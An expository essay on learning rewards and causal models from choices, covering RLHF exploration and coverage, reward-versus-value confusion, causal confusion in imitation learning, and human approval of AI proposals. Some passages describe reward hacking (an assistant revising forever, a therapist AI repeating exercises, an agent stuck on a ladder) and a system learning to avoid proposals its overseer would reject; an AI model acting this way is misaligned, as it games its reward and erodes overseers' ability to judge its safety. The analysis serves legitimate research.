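An analyst sometimes has to act in a new environment while several rewards are still possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three approaches. The analyst can pick any reward that fits and hope it is right, choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, or minimise the average loss across the remaining rewards, which is the approach they favour. Because the value of any behaviour is proportional to the reward, minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward.

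The answer depends on how the analyst weights the rewards. Suppose the residence and moving rewards are both still possible when the flood closes the road. After the cost of petrol, setting out is worth −1 a year under the residence reward and 8 under the moving reward, while staying at home is worth 0 under both. With equal weights, setting out averages 3.5, so the analyst sends the worker on a pointless drive every year. Minimising the worst loss leads to the same choice, because setting out could lose only 1 while staying could lose 8. Both methods favour the moving reward only because its numbers are larger.

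Lazzati and Metelli find a related problem with the usual choice of giving equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1. This choice makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others before the analyst has seen any data. They propose weights that make every behaviour equally likely in advance, and they derive a formula for the resulting average reward. This removes one arbitrary preference from the calculation, but the analyst still can't tell which reward the worker has. If the worker is optimal, the analyst could find out by watching what they do on one day of the flood.

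## Learning from people's comparisons of language-model answers

Developers of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, face much the same problem as the analyst in the canteen. They want to know how much people value each possible answer to a prompt. People find it hard to score an answer meaningfully, but they can usually pick the better of two, so developers collect these choices and infer a reward function from them.

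Learning from people's comparisons of language-model answers is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe three stages. The developer trains the language model on answers written by people, fits a reward model that predicts how much people would like an answer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If the developer keeps collecting comparisons, the adjusted model determines which answers people compare next. Once it nearly always gives the answer that looks best, the record of comparisons has the same gaps as the records of a decision-maker who always chooses the best option.

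### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard formula dates from 1952 and is the softmax model with two options and $k=1$. If $r(a)$ is the reward of answer $a$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If people prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons, A's reward is higher by $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx1$. With many answers, the developer maximises the sum of $\ln\sigma(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser}))$ to find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

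The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its result. The amount added can also vary between prompts, because people compare answers to the same prompt. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether the best answer to a medical question is better than the best answer to a riddle, but a developer doesn't need to know that to pick an answer to either.

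### Which answers the comparisons connect

Suppose people compare A only with B, and C only with D, and prefer A and C 73% of the time. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 fit these choices, but so do 1, 0, 101 and 100. The data contain no information about A against C. Comparing B with C would supply it, because

$$r(A)-r(C)=\bigl[r(A)-r(B)\bigr]+\bigl[r(B)-r(C)\bigr].$$

In general, with unlimited data, we can work out the difference in reward between two answers if a chain of comparisons links them (for example, A and C are linked if people compared A with B and B with C), but otherwise we can learn nothing about it.

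An estimate is imprecise when it depends on a link with few comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons of A and B, the standard error of their difference is 0.07. If people compare B and C only ten times and are evenly split, the standard error of that difference is 0.63. The standard error of the difference between A and C, which are linked only through B, is then 0.64.

A reward model built from a neural network will produce a number for A against C even if no comparisons connect them, by generalising from features that the answers share. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify the weights only in directions in which the compared answers differ, as with the delivery driver whose routes all crossed one toll bridge. If every answer in the data is polite, the predicted reward of a rude one depends on how the developer built the network rather than on people's choices.

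### When the answers become uniform

Suppose a language model answers a prompt with A 98% of the time and with B and C 1% of the time each. The developer draws 10,000 pairs of answers from it. About 9,604 pairs contain A twice, 196 contain A and B, 196 contain A and C, and 2 contain B and C. Real answers rarely match word for word, but comparisons between near-identical ones only measure the effect of small changes in wording. A fourth answer, D, that the model gives once in a million times has a 2% chance of appearing in any of these pairs, and if it doesn't appear, the comparisons put no limits on what its reward could be.

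Training pushes the model towards this kind of uniformity. In the final stage, the developer usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the reference model's probability, the objective is

$$E_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,E_{a\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right],$$

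and the model that maximises it is

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty. Li and Yan cite values of about 0.01 and 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained in this way. With $\beta=0.02$, an estimated reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds against the worse answer by $e^{25}$, or 72 billion, but people would still prefer the worse answer in 38% of comparisons. People's choices are noisy enough to reveal the size of the gap, but they rarely get to compare the two answers because the model almost never produces the worse one.

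### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the data include the answers about which a conclusion is wanted. Researchers measure it with coefficients that are larger when coverage is worse. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare how much the features of answers vary under two models. Let $\Sigma_{\text{target}}$ be the covariance matrix of the features when answers come from the model the developer wants to reach, and $\Sigma_{\text{data}}$ the same matrix for the model that supplied the data. Their coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which

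$$\Sigma_{\text{target}}\preceq C\,\Sigma_{\text{data}},$$

so that no direction varies more than $C$ times as much under the target as in the data. Suppose there are only two answers, and the target model gives each half the time, while the model that supplied the data gives B only 1% of the time. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, so $C$ is about 25. That matches the share of pairs that contain both answers, which is 50% under the target but only 2% in the data.

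*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder coefficient, the largest ratio of any pair's probability under the target to its probability in the data. In this example it is 2,500, but that figure comes from the pair of B with itself, which people don't need to compare. If the data never include B, overlap fails and both coefficients are infinite.

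### Optimism that avoids the best answer

The usual remedy for missing data is optimism, which means giving a bonus to whatever the learner has tried least. This worked for separate options but is harder to apply to comparisons. If nobody has compared answers A and B, the gap between them is uncertain in both directions, so the learner could give the bonus to either one.

Li and Yan give an example in which this fails badly. Answer A has a reward of 1, answers B and C have rewards of 0, and the reference model gives each a third of the time. An existing algorithm, VPO, draws both answers in each comparison from the current model. It then picks rewards that fit the choices so far and also make the best achievable model look much better than a fixed benchmark. The benchmark here gives A more than half the time.

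The first pair leaves out A with probability 4/9. The choices then involve only B and C, so they are consistent with any reward for A. The benchmark looks worst when A's reward is as low as possible, so the algorithm gives A the lowest permitted reward and gives B or C the highest, $r_{\max}$. The updated model produces A with probability at most $1/(2+e^{r_{\max}/\beta})$, which is about 1 in 485 million if $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$. The next pair will therefore almost certainly leave out A too. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the objective stays at least 0.5 below its maximum for the first $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ comparisons, or about 243 million here.

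Other algorithms compare each new answer with one from the reference model. This fails if the reference nearly always gives a useless answer. Suppose the useless answer has a reward of 0 and two good ones have rewards of 10 and 8. Both good answers beat the useless one almost every time, with odds of 22,000 and 3,000 to 1, so it is hard to tell from the results which is better. In a direct comparison, people would prefer the better one 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove a much smaller loss in this case, at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64, but it can also last for thousands of comparisons.

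Li and Yan propose using the current model as the benchmark and drawing one answer from the model before each update and one after it. In the three-answer example, the benchmark would then consist mainly of B and C, so optimism would favour A, and the next pair would probably compare A with one of the others. They prove that the total loss over $T$ comparisons grows like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with no factor exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$. This rate is close to $\sqrt T$ when the penalty is weak. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and its simplest version also assumes that the reference model doesn't strongly favour answers that people dislike. The paper contains no experiments.

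### When greedy sampling is enough

Wu and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their algorithm fits the rewards without adding a bonus for uncertainty, adopts the model that would be best if the fitted rewards were correct, and draws one answer from that model and one from the reference. They call this greedy sampling and prove that its total loss grows only like $\log T$.

The total loss grows slowly because, with the penalty in place, the loss at each step is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error in the estimated rewards. If informative comparisons arrive at a steady rate, the squared error after $t$ of them is roughly proportional to $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ up to $T$ grows like $\ln T$. The coffee shop could not keep its loss this low because every experiment with its price cost money. Here the loss counts only the current model's answers, so the steady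 supply of reference answers adds nothing to it.

The two sets of results are compatible. The proof assumes that the true reward function is on a finite list of candidates and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound on rewards means that no answer can beat another more than 73% of the time, which rules out Li and Yan's example with the useless reference. Their three-answer example doesn't contradict the proof either, because the reference supplies A in a third of the comparisons.

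The limit on the loss also contains a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta=1$. Wu and colleagues used that value in simulations with six possible answers, and greedy sampling lost only slightly more than optimistic methods. With $\beta=0.02$, the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, so the limit is too large to be useful for any realistic number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary.

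### Is it the penalty that keeps the data informative?

Wu and colleagues attribute their result to the penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each answer's probability at or above $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference model.

We can test this explanation by varying the penalty. Suppose the reference gives A and B half the time each, and early bad luck has left B's estimated reward 0.5 below A's. The table shows how many comparisons it would take to collect 100 that contain both answers if the estimate stayed the same.

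| $\beta$ | Chance that the current model gives B | Both answers from the current model | One answer from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 213 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7,500 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 72 billion | 3.6 trillion | 200 |

A strong penalty keeps the model's own answers varied enough to correct the mistake. With a weak penalty, the model is in practice an optimal chooser, but Wu and colleagues' algorithm still explores because the reference model's answers provide the useful variation.

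Neither source of variation helps much with an answer that the reference hardly ever gives. If B's probability under the reference were one in a million, the figures in the last column would range from about 62 million with the strongest penalty to 100 million with the weakest. If that probability were zero, the penalised target would never give B either, so the regret would be zero even if people would have loved B. The claim that "greedy sampling suffices" therefore applies only to finding the best model close to the reference. A developer who wants answers the reference wouldn't give has to look for them deliberately.

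### Coverage that improves during training

Drawing both answers from the current model can also work if the developer collects enough comparisons before each update. Kim and colleagues study this for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

Suppose the base model gives B only 1% of the time, but B's reward is 0.46 higher than A's. With $\beta=0.1$, the target model gives each answer half the time. A batch of 10,000 pairs from the base model contains about 198 with both answers, so the estimated reward gap has a standard error of 0.15. The model updated with this estimate will typically give B between 19% and 81% of the time. A second batch, drawn from the updated model, contains at least 3,000 such pairs, and the next update typically brings B's share to between 41% and 59%. If the second batch had also come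 from the base model, the range would be 26% to 74%.

A first batch that is too small can worsen coverage. A batch of 100 pairs would contain about two with both answers, and if people happened to prefer A both times, the update would make B even rarer. Kim and colleagues prove that once batches exceed a threshold set by the coverage coefficient, each update improves coverage and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They put the total at about $C\ln(1/\epsilon)$ comparisons for an error of $\epsilon$, compared with $C/\epsilon^2$ for methods that use only the base model's answers. For a $C$ of one million and an error of 0.01, that is 4.6 million against 10 billion, ignoring constants. The $C\ln(1/\epsilon)$ total can apply only while poor coverage is the main obstacle, because even with ideal pairs it takes about $4/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, or 40,000, to estimate a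 reward gap that precisely.

The proof assumes Bradley–Terry choices and a target model that a weighted sum of known features can describe, whose answers vary in every feature. The developer still has to overcome the base model's poor coverage, but only in the first batch. As an alternative, Kim and colleagues design a mixture of answers in advance so that the pairs cover all the features. This method doesn't depend on the base model's coverage and needs only two rounds. They report that in practical alignment tasks, methods that kept sampling from the current model outperformed those that didn't, and improved steadily from round to round.

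Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that relying on the model's own randomness is inefficient when good answers rarely appear by chance. After a few unfavourable comparisons, the model may stop giving a kind of answer before anyone has judged it properly. Their algorithm, DEPO, adds a bonus for pairs unlike those in the record. If $\psi$ is the difference in features between two answers, and $\psi_s$ is the same difference for past pair $s$, the bonus is proportional to

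$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top}H^{-1}\psi},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^{\top}.$$

With a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, and $\lambda=1$, the bonus shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 99 comparisons. For real answers, the features come from the language model's internal activations.

Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently outperformed strong alternatives across benchmarks and needed fewer comparisons. Their proof assumes that the expected comparisons in every round already cover every direction in the feature space. This is false if all the answers are nearly the same, so the proof is less relevant to a model that has become uniform. The practical version also computes the bonus only for pairs the model has already produced, so the bonus can affect unseen answers only through features they share with answers in those pairs.

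### When people judge where an answer leads

All these methods assume that people choose according to the reward of what they see. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumed she preferred the taste would cook more vegetables, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

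In a sequence of decisions, the reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its value $V$ also includes what the person expects to follow. Suppose people compare two steps from the same starting point, one leading to $s$ and the other to $s'$, and choose by value. A Bradley–Terry fit that attributes their choices to reward will produce estimates $\hat r$ with

$$\hat r(s)-\hat r(s')=V(s)-V(s').$$

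If the comparisons connect all the states, $\hat r$ equals $V$ plus a constant, so the data identify $V$ up to a constant rather than the reward. Better exploration can't fix this, because the result already assumes unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states.

Using values as rewards can have serious consequences. Suppose an automated assistant waits an average of 15 weeks for a grant competition to open, spends a week on an application at a cost of 1, and receives a grant worth 20 the week after. It earns 19 in each 17-week cycle, or about 1.1 a week. Relative to waiting, the application stage has a value of 16.8 and receiving the grant has a value of 18.9. If a developer uses these values as rewards, the assistant does best by revising the application forever, which actually loses 1 a week. Under these rewards, revising scores 16.8 a week, while the full cycle averages 2.1.

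Marklund and colleagues analyse a three-state example with this structure and prove that even a slight confusion of reward with value can lead to the worst possible behaviour. With the numbers above, a mixture of 87% reward and 13% value is enough. The failure occurs when the agent can't reach the real goal often but can often reach an intermediate step towards it. They cite a 2018 study of Atari games in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

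The problem is probably greater in long conversations, because an answer to a one-off question may leave little future to anticipate. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, so it earns a reward, but a cured patient stops coming. The therapist might therefore repeat the one-minute exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem about complex environments to future work.

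People might instead judge each step by how far it falls short of the best one available. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that this assumption describes real choices better than one based on reward alone.

It also proves that, with unlimited data, a fit based on this assumption identifies the best behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose this way but the developer assumes they choose by reward. The fit then recovers each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Using these advantages as rewards is a form of potential shaping, so the best behaviour stays the same. In the grant example, another week of revision would score −2.1 and submitting would score 0. Marklund and colleagues note, however, that agents did poorly in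 tests when the learned advantages were only approximate.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes fitting reward and value together, scoring each sequence of steps by the rewards along the way plus the value of the state where it ends. In a simulation, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but one wrongly believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The fit recovered the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. The simulated people followed the assumed formula exactly, which real people may not.

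Learning was faster when both sequences ended in the same state, because the value of that state cancels out. It can't cancel out in comparisons of single answers, where each answer's reward and the value of what follows it always appear as a sum. No number of these comparisons can separate the two, so the developer would need people to compare longer stretches of conversation, including some that reach the same point by different routes. That takes more effort, and *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes proposals for sharing the work with AI systems. In one of them, an AI system chooses between two sequences and gives a brief reason, and a person only has to agree or disagree.

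## Learning what an AI system's actions do from human decisions

People can compare two of an AI system's answers by reading them, but they can't see what an action does until the system takes it. If the system needs a person's approval before it acts, the record contains results only for actions the person thought acceptable.

### Accepted and rejected proposals

Suppose an AI system proposes changes to a company's servers, and an engineer accepts or rejects each one. Of 1,000 proposals, the engineer accepts 800, and 16 of these changes cause an outage. The record has no outcomes for the 200 rejected changes, just as bail records have none for defendants the judge jailed. Without the engineer, between 16 and 216 of the 1,000 changes would have caused an outage, a rate of 1.6% to 21.6%.

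Assuming that the engineer always makes the best decision raises the lower limit but leaves the upper limit at 21.6%. Suppose a successful change saves an hour of work and an outage loses nine. A change that causes an outage with probability $h$ is then worth $(1-h)-9h=1-10h$ hours, so the engineer rejects it if $h$ is above 10%. On average, at least 10% of the rejected changes would therefore have caused outages, which raises the lower limit to 36 outages in 1,000, or 3.6%. The accepted changes saved 784 − 144 = 640 hours, and the rejected ones would have lost between 0 and 1,800. A developer can conclude that the engineer's rejections did no harm on average, but not whether the system could work alone.

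The developer could instead train a model to predict the engineer's decisions. Every proposal has a decision, so no training data is missing. But the model will copy the engineer's mistakes. If the engineer wrongly considers a certain kind of backup dangerous, the model will reject it too, and the mistake will go uncorrected because rejected backups are never run.

Rewarding the system for accepted proposals creates another gap, because the system will stop making the kinds of proposal that the engineer rejects. A later record might then show 1,000 acceptances out of 1,000. The changes could all be safe, or the engineer could be unable to see what is wrong with them. Outages would distinguish these cases only if they happened soon enough for someone to connect them with the change.

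### Mistaking a cue for a reason

Developers also use records of expert decisions to train systems that act in the expert's place. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how a model can predict these actions well and still act badly. In the paper's example, a model learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

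Suppose the video has ten frames a second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when braking starts and when it stops, which is 2 frames in 600, so it is 99.7% accurate. A model that brakes for pedestrians but misreads 1% of frames would be less accurate. But when the system is driving, the light comes on only after the system has braked, so a system that follows the light rule never starts braking.

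A model can therefore drive worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of driving in a realistic video game that compared a model given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The first model predicted the expert's actions better, but it averaged 2.9 interventions and 6.5 collisions, while the second averaged 1.3 interventions and 3.4 collisions. The results varied widely around these averages. In their own tests on simple control tasks and Atari games, models given the expert's previous action needed many more demonstrations or failed altogether.

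Their remedy first trains a single network to imitate the expert with any subset of the observed variables switched off. With 30 variables there are about a billion subsets, so the method estimates how much each variable helps or hurts instead of testing every subset. The estimates come from interventions, in which either the system acts using different subsets and the developer records the total reward, or the developer asks the expert what they would do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. A standard causal-discovery algorithm could not do this from the recordings alone, because it assumes faithfulness, which fails here as it did for Kennaway's controllers.

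Letting the system act worked better than asking an expert what to do. In two control tasks, de Haan and colleagues found the right variables after tens of runs. In two of three Atari games, the system that acted did as well as one that had never seen the misleading cue, whereas expert answers did not help in any of the three. The method needs variables that separate the real reasons for a decision from misleading cues, and it was tested on tasks simpler than real driving.

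The later paper *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the case where the misleading cue is the expert's previous action. Because the developer knows in advance which cue to distrust, the system can learn from recordings without acting during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state instead. In the driving example, the developer would start some demonstrations with the brake light on and others with it off. Earlier braking didn't cause the light's starting state, so the driver's first action helps to show whether the light matters. Under certain assumptions, the method never discards an observation that influences the expert. It needs neither rewards nor extra questions for the expert, but the paper tests it on only two illustrative control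 tasks.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

A different error occurs when the expert knew something that the record lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box, so the record shows each box opened half the time and a prize every time. A model trained on this record picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. That prediction would be correct if the expert had picked the box, but the model's real chance of finding the prize is 50%.

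Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. It comes from using the wrong formula to update the probabilities of the hidden fact $\theta$, here the location of the prize. After an action $a$ and a result $o$, the two possible updates are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

An update on an expert's action should include the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, because the choice reveals what the expert knows. An update on the model's own action should leave this factor out, because the model chose the action without knowing $\theta$. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as an intervention from outside, which is evidence about the action's consequences but not its causes.

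The wrong update can raise the probability that an option is the best just after it has failed. In another example from the paper, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others pay out 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The first formula raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33%, because it treats the model's choice as the expert's, and the expert's choice would be stronger evidence for the machine than one loss is against it. The second formula lowers the probability to 8%. In three simulated runs of 20 plays, the model with the wrong update settled on an inferior machine twice, while the model with the right one was playing mostly the best machine by the end of every run.

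A language model can make this error whenever it continues a conversation that includes its own earlier words. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may later treat the guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu. The error is small when the rest of the conversation reveals what an expert would have known. If developers add the model's text to its training data as though people had written it, the next round of training reinforces the error.

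Ortega and colleagues correct the error by having the model choose its own actions during training. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done at each point. The developer adjusts the model towards the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the model's action. The model therefore learns to predict the expert's next action after choices that the expert did not make.

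This requires an expert who is available throughout training. When the model's action differs from the recorded one, a recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the model's action can't be used instead, because the hidden fact may have been different in that episode. More recordings don't help either. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described training from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

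### Learning to experiment by imitation

Recordings are more useful when they show an expert finding something out. For *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a system to imitate an expert working with five variables connected in an unknown way. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as far as possible. Variable D did not influence variable E in any training example.

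The researchers then tested the system in a case where D had the strongest influence on E. The system ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and achieved nearly the best possible reward. Its actions matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had led to the highest value. In a version with ten variables, the system also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen an expert test that combination.

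Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples of experiments on objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In the examples, the property that mattered was always one of the same two. The model could also handle cases where the third mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

These results partly answer Ortega and colleagues by showing that a system can learn a useful strategy from recordings even when some causes are hidden. But the expert deliberately tried actions that were not yet known to be best, so the recordings contained variation that an optimal chooser's record lacks. The system also had to experiment during the test rather than only watch. The tests used small networks of causes without feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also train by acting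 to learn more robust strategies.

### Recovering a model of the environment from choices

Optimal choices can reveal how an environment works if the analyst sees how they change when the environment changes. Suppose a system predicts each night whether a server will crash and scores one point for a correct prediction. The server crashes with an unknown probability $p$. The developer can also crash it on purpose with probability $q$, and tells the system what $q$ is. The total probability of a crash is then $q+(1-q)p$, and an optimal system starts predicting a crash once this exceeds one half. If the switch occurs at $q^*$, then

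$$p=\frac{1/2-q^*}{1-q^*}.$$

A switch at 37.5% means that $p$ is 20%. If the developer doubles the server's load and the switch moves to 16.7%, then $p$ has risen to 40%, so the developer has measured how load affects crashes without recording any.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a much more general result. Suppose the analyst knows which decision is optimal under every mixture of such changes, applied to every variable in the environment. In almost all environments, the analyst can then work out which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, for all the variables that influence the agent's score, including those the agent never observes. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the analyst's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

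The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions. To learn what actions do, the analyst can vary the agent's goals instead. Suppose a repair robot must try to restart a machine 100 times, after committing to either "at most $k$ restarts will work" or "more than $k$ will work". An optimal robot picks whichever is more likely. If it picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 69 and "at most $k$" from 70 onwards, the median number of successes is 70, so a restart works about 70% of the time.

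Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use choices like this to recover the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.7$ and $n=100$, this is 6.5 percentage points for an optimal agent and 9.2 for one that succeeds only half as often. An agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action reveals nothing about $P$, because its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1.

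In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the result that requires only low average regret and also covers agents that choose partly at random. When an agent can't see the full state, its choices may not determine these probabilities, but Nayebi shows that it still can't perform well unless its memory distinguishes situations that call for different predictions.

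Even an analyst who knows the exact probabilities can't answer some questions. If a restart and a software patch each fix 70% of faults, the analyst can't tell whether a server that recovered after a restart would also have recovered after a patch. The analyst also can't always tell which of two variables that change together influences the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without this knowledge, but needs it to cope when the environment changes.

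### Predicting the system in new conditions

A developer may also want to predict a system's decisions after a change the system has never encountered. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effect of each in the patients it has treated. In 40% of patients, blood pressure is naturally at a certain level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half. The hospital now wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

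The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond at the new level. If everyone were at that level, treatment 1 could work for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. The system might expect treatment 1 to be up to 80 percentage points better than treatment 0 or up to 40 points worse, so nobody can predict which it will choose. If 80% of patients had naturally been at that level, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 80% to 100% for treatment 1 and 40% to 60% for treatment 0. The developer could then be certain the system would not choose treatment 0.

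These bounds require outcomes for both treatments, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a system whose recorded choices were completely predictable. They suggest that the condition may be reasonable if the system explored before settling on a course of action. They also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a system considers its own decisions harmful or unfair. The table shows what each result uses instead of the variation missing from an optimal chooser's record.

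| Result | What varies | What else the analyst assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | The environment, in every mixture of changes to its variables | The agent knows about each change, its decisions don't affect the environment, and the analyst knows its aim |
| Richens and colleagues | The goal, over many steps | The agent sees the full state, can reach every state from every other, and does nearly as well as possible on the test goals |
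| Nayebi, when the agent sees the full state | The goal, over many steps | As in the row above, but the agent has to do well only on average |
| Bellot and colleagues | The decision, with every option occurring in the record | The agent chooses what it expects to be best, and is right about each decision's effects in the original environment |

The assumptions about competence can be hard to satisfy. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. A system trained only on the engineer's decisions and the outages that followed has no evidence about the effects of rejected changes, so questioning it can't provide that evidence. Kennaway's controller held its outcome on target without measuring the disturbance. This doesn't contradict these theorems, because the controller had only one kind of task.

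### Intervening before anyone trusts the system

The forum post *Problems with learning values from observation* describes a dilemma for developers who want a system to learn what people value before they let it act. In its example, an imaginary brain chemical called Utopamine makes people happy and, above a certain concentration, also makes them smile. A system that only watches people may conclude that smiling contributes to happiness. An experiment would correct this mistake, but the developers only let the system watch because they did not yet trust it to act. The post concludes that developers may need to make such a system safe enough to run experiments before they know that it shares their aims.

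One commenter replied that observation can sometimes be enough. If the chemical's concentration, smiling and happiness each vary a little for independent reasons, smiling will be unrelated to happiness among people with the same concentration. With exact measurements of the chemical, even an ordinary regression of happiness on concentration and smiling would give smiling no weight, so the example works best for a system that measures the chemical badly or not at all. But the reply depends on independent variation, which a careful decision-maker removes. Another commenter objected that the example concerns causes, not values. That is true, but a system that mistakes the cause of happiness may try to make people smile instead of making them happy.

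Simulation lets a system try rejected actions without affecting anyone. Suppose the company runs the engineer's 200 rejected changes on a copy of its servers, and 50 of them cause outages. If the copy gives the wrong result for at most 10% of these changes, between 30 and 70 would have caused real outages. The system's unsupervised outage rate would then be between 4.6% and 8.6%, compared with the original upper limit of 21.6%. The company can measure the copy's error rate on the accepted changes, but has to assume that it is no higher for the rejected ones. A simulator fitted only to the record wouldn't help, because it would extrapolate from accepted changes to rejected ones. The system must also be unable to affect the real servers through the copy.

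Asking people is less risky, but it reveals what they believe, which may be wrong. The engineer could say whether they would accept a change if a backup had just finished, or if the servers were less busy. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, their method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Answers to many such questions could therefore reveal the engineer's model, including any false beliefs about backups.

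Explanations can resolve ambiguities in the record. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. Systems that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, while those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Explanations would therefore help a system when its expert gives the right reason, but the system would follow a wrong reason just as readily.

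The engineer can measure real outcomes without giving the system more freedom by approving several options and letting a random number generator pick one. Suppose the engineer would accept either a restart or a return to the previous software version for each of 500 faults, and the generator assigns 250 faults to each option. If restarts fix 200 faults and the older version fixes 225, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Recording which option the engineer would have chosen also shows whether their judgement improves the average result. The system doesn't decide which experiment to run, but it still influences the results by deciding which options to propose. The engineer can reduce that influence by adding options from other sources.

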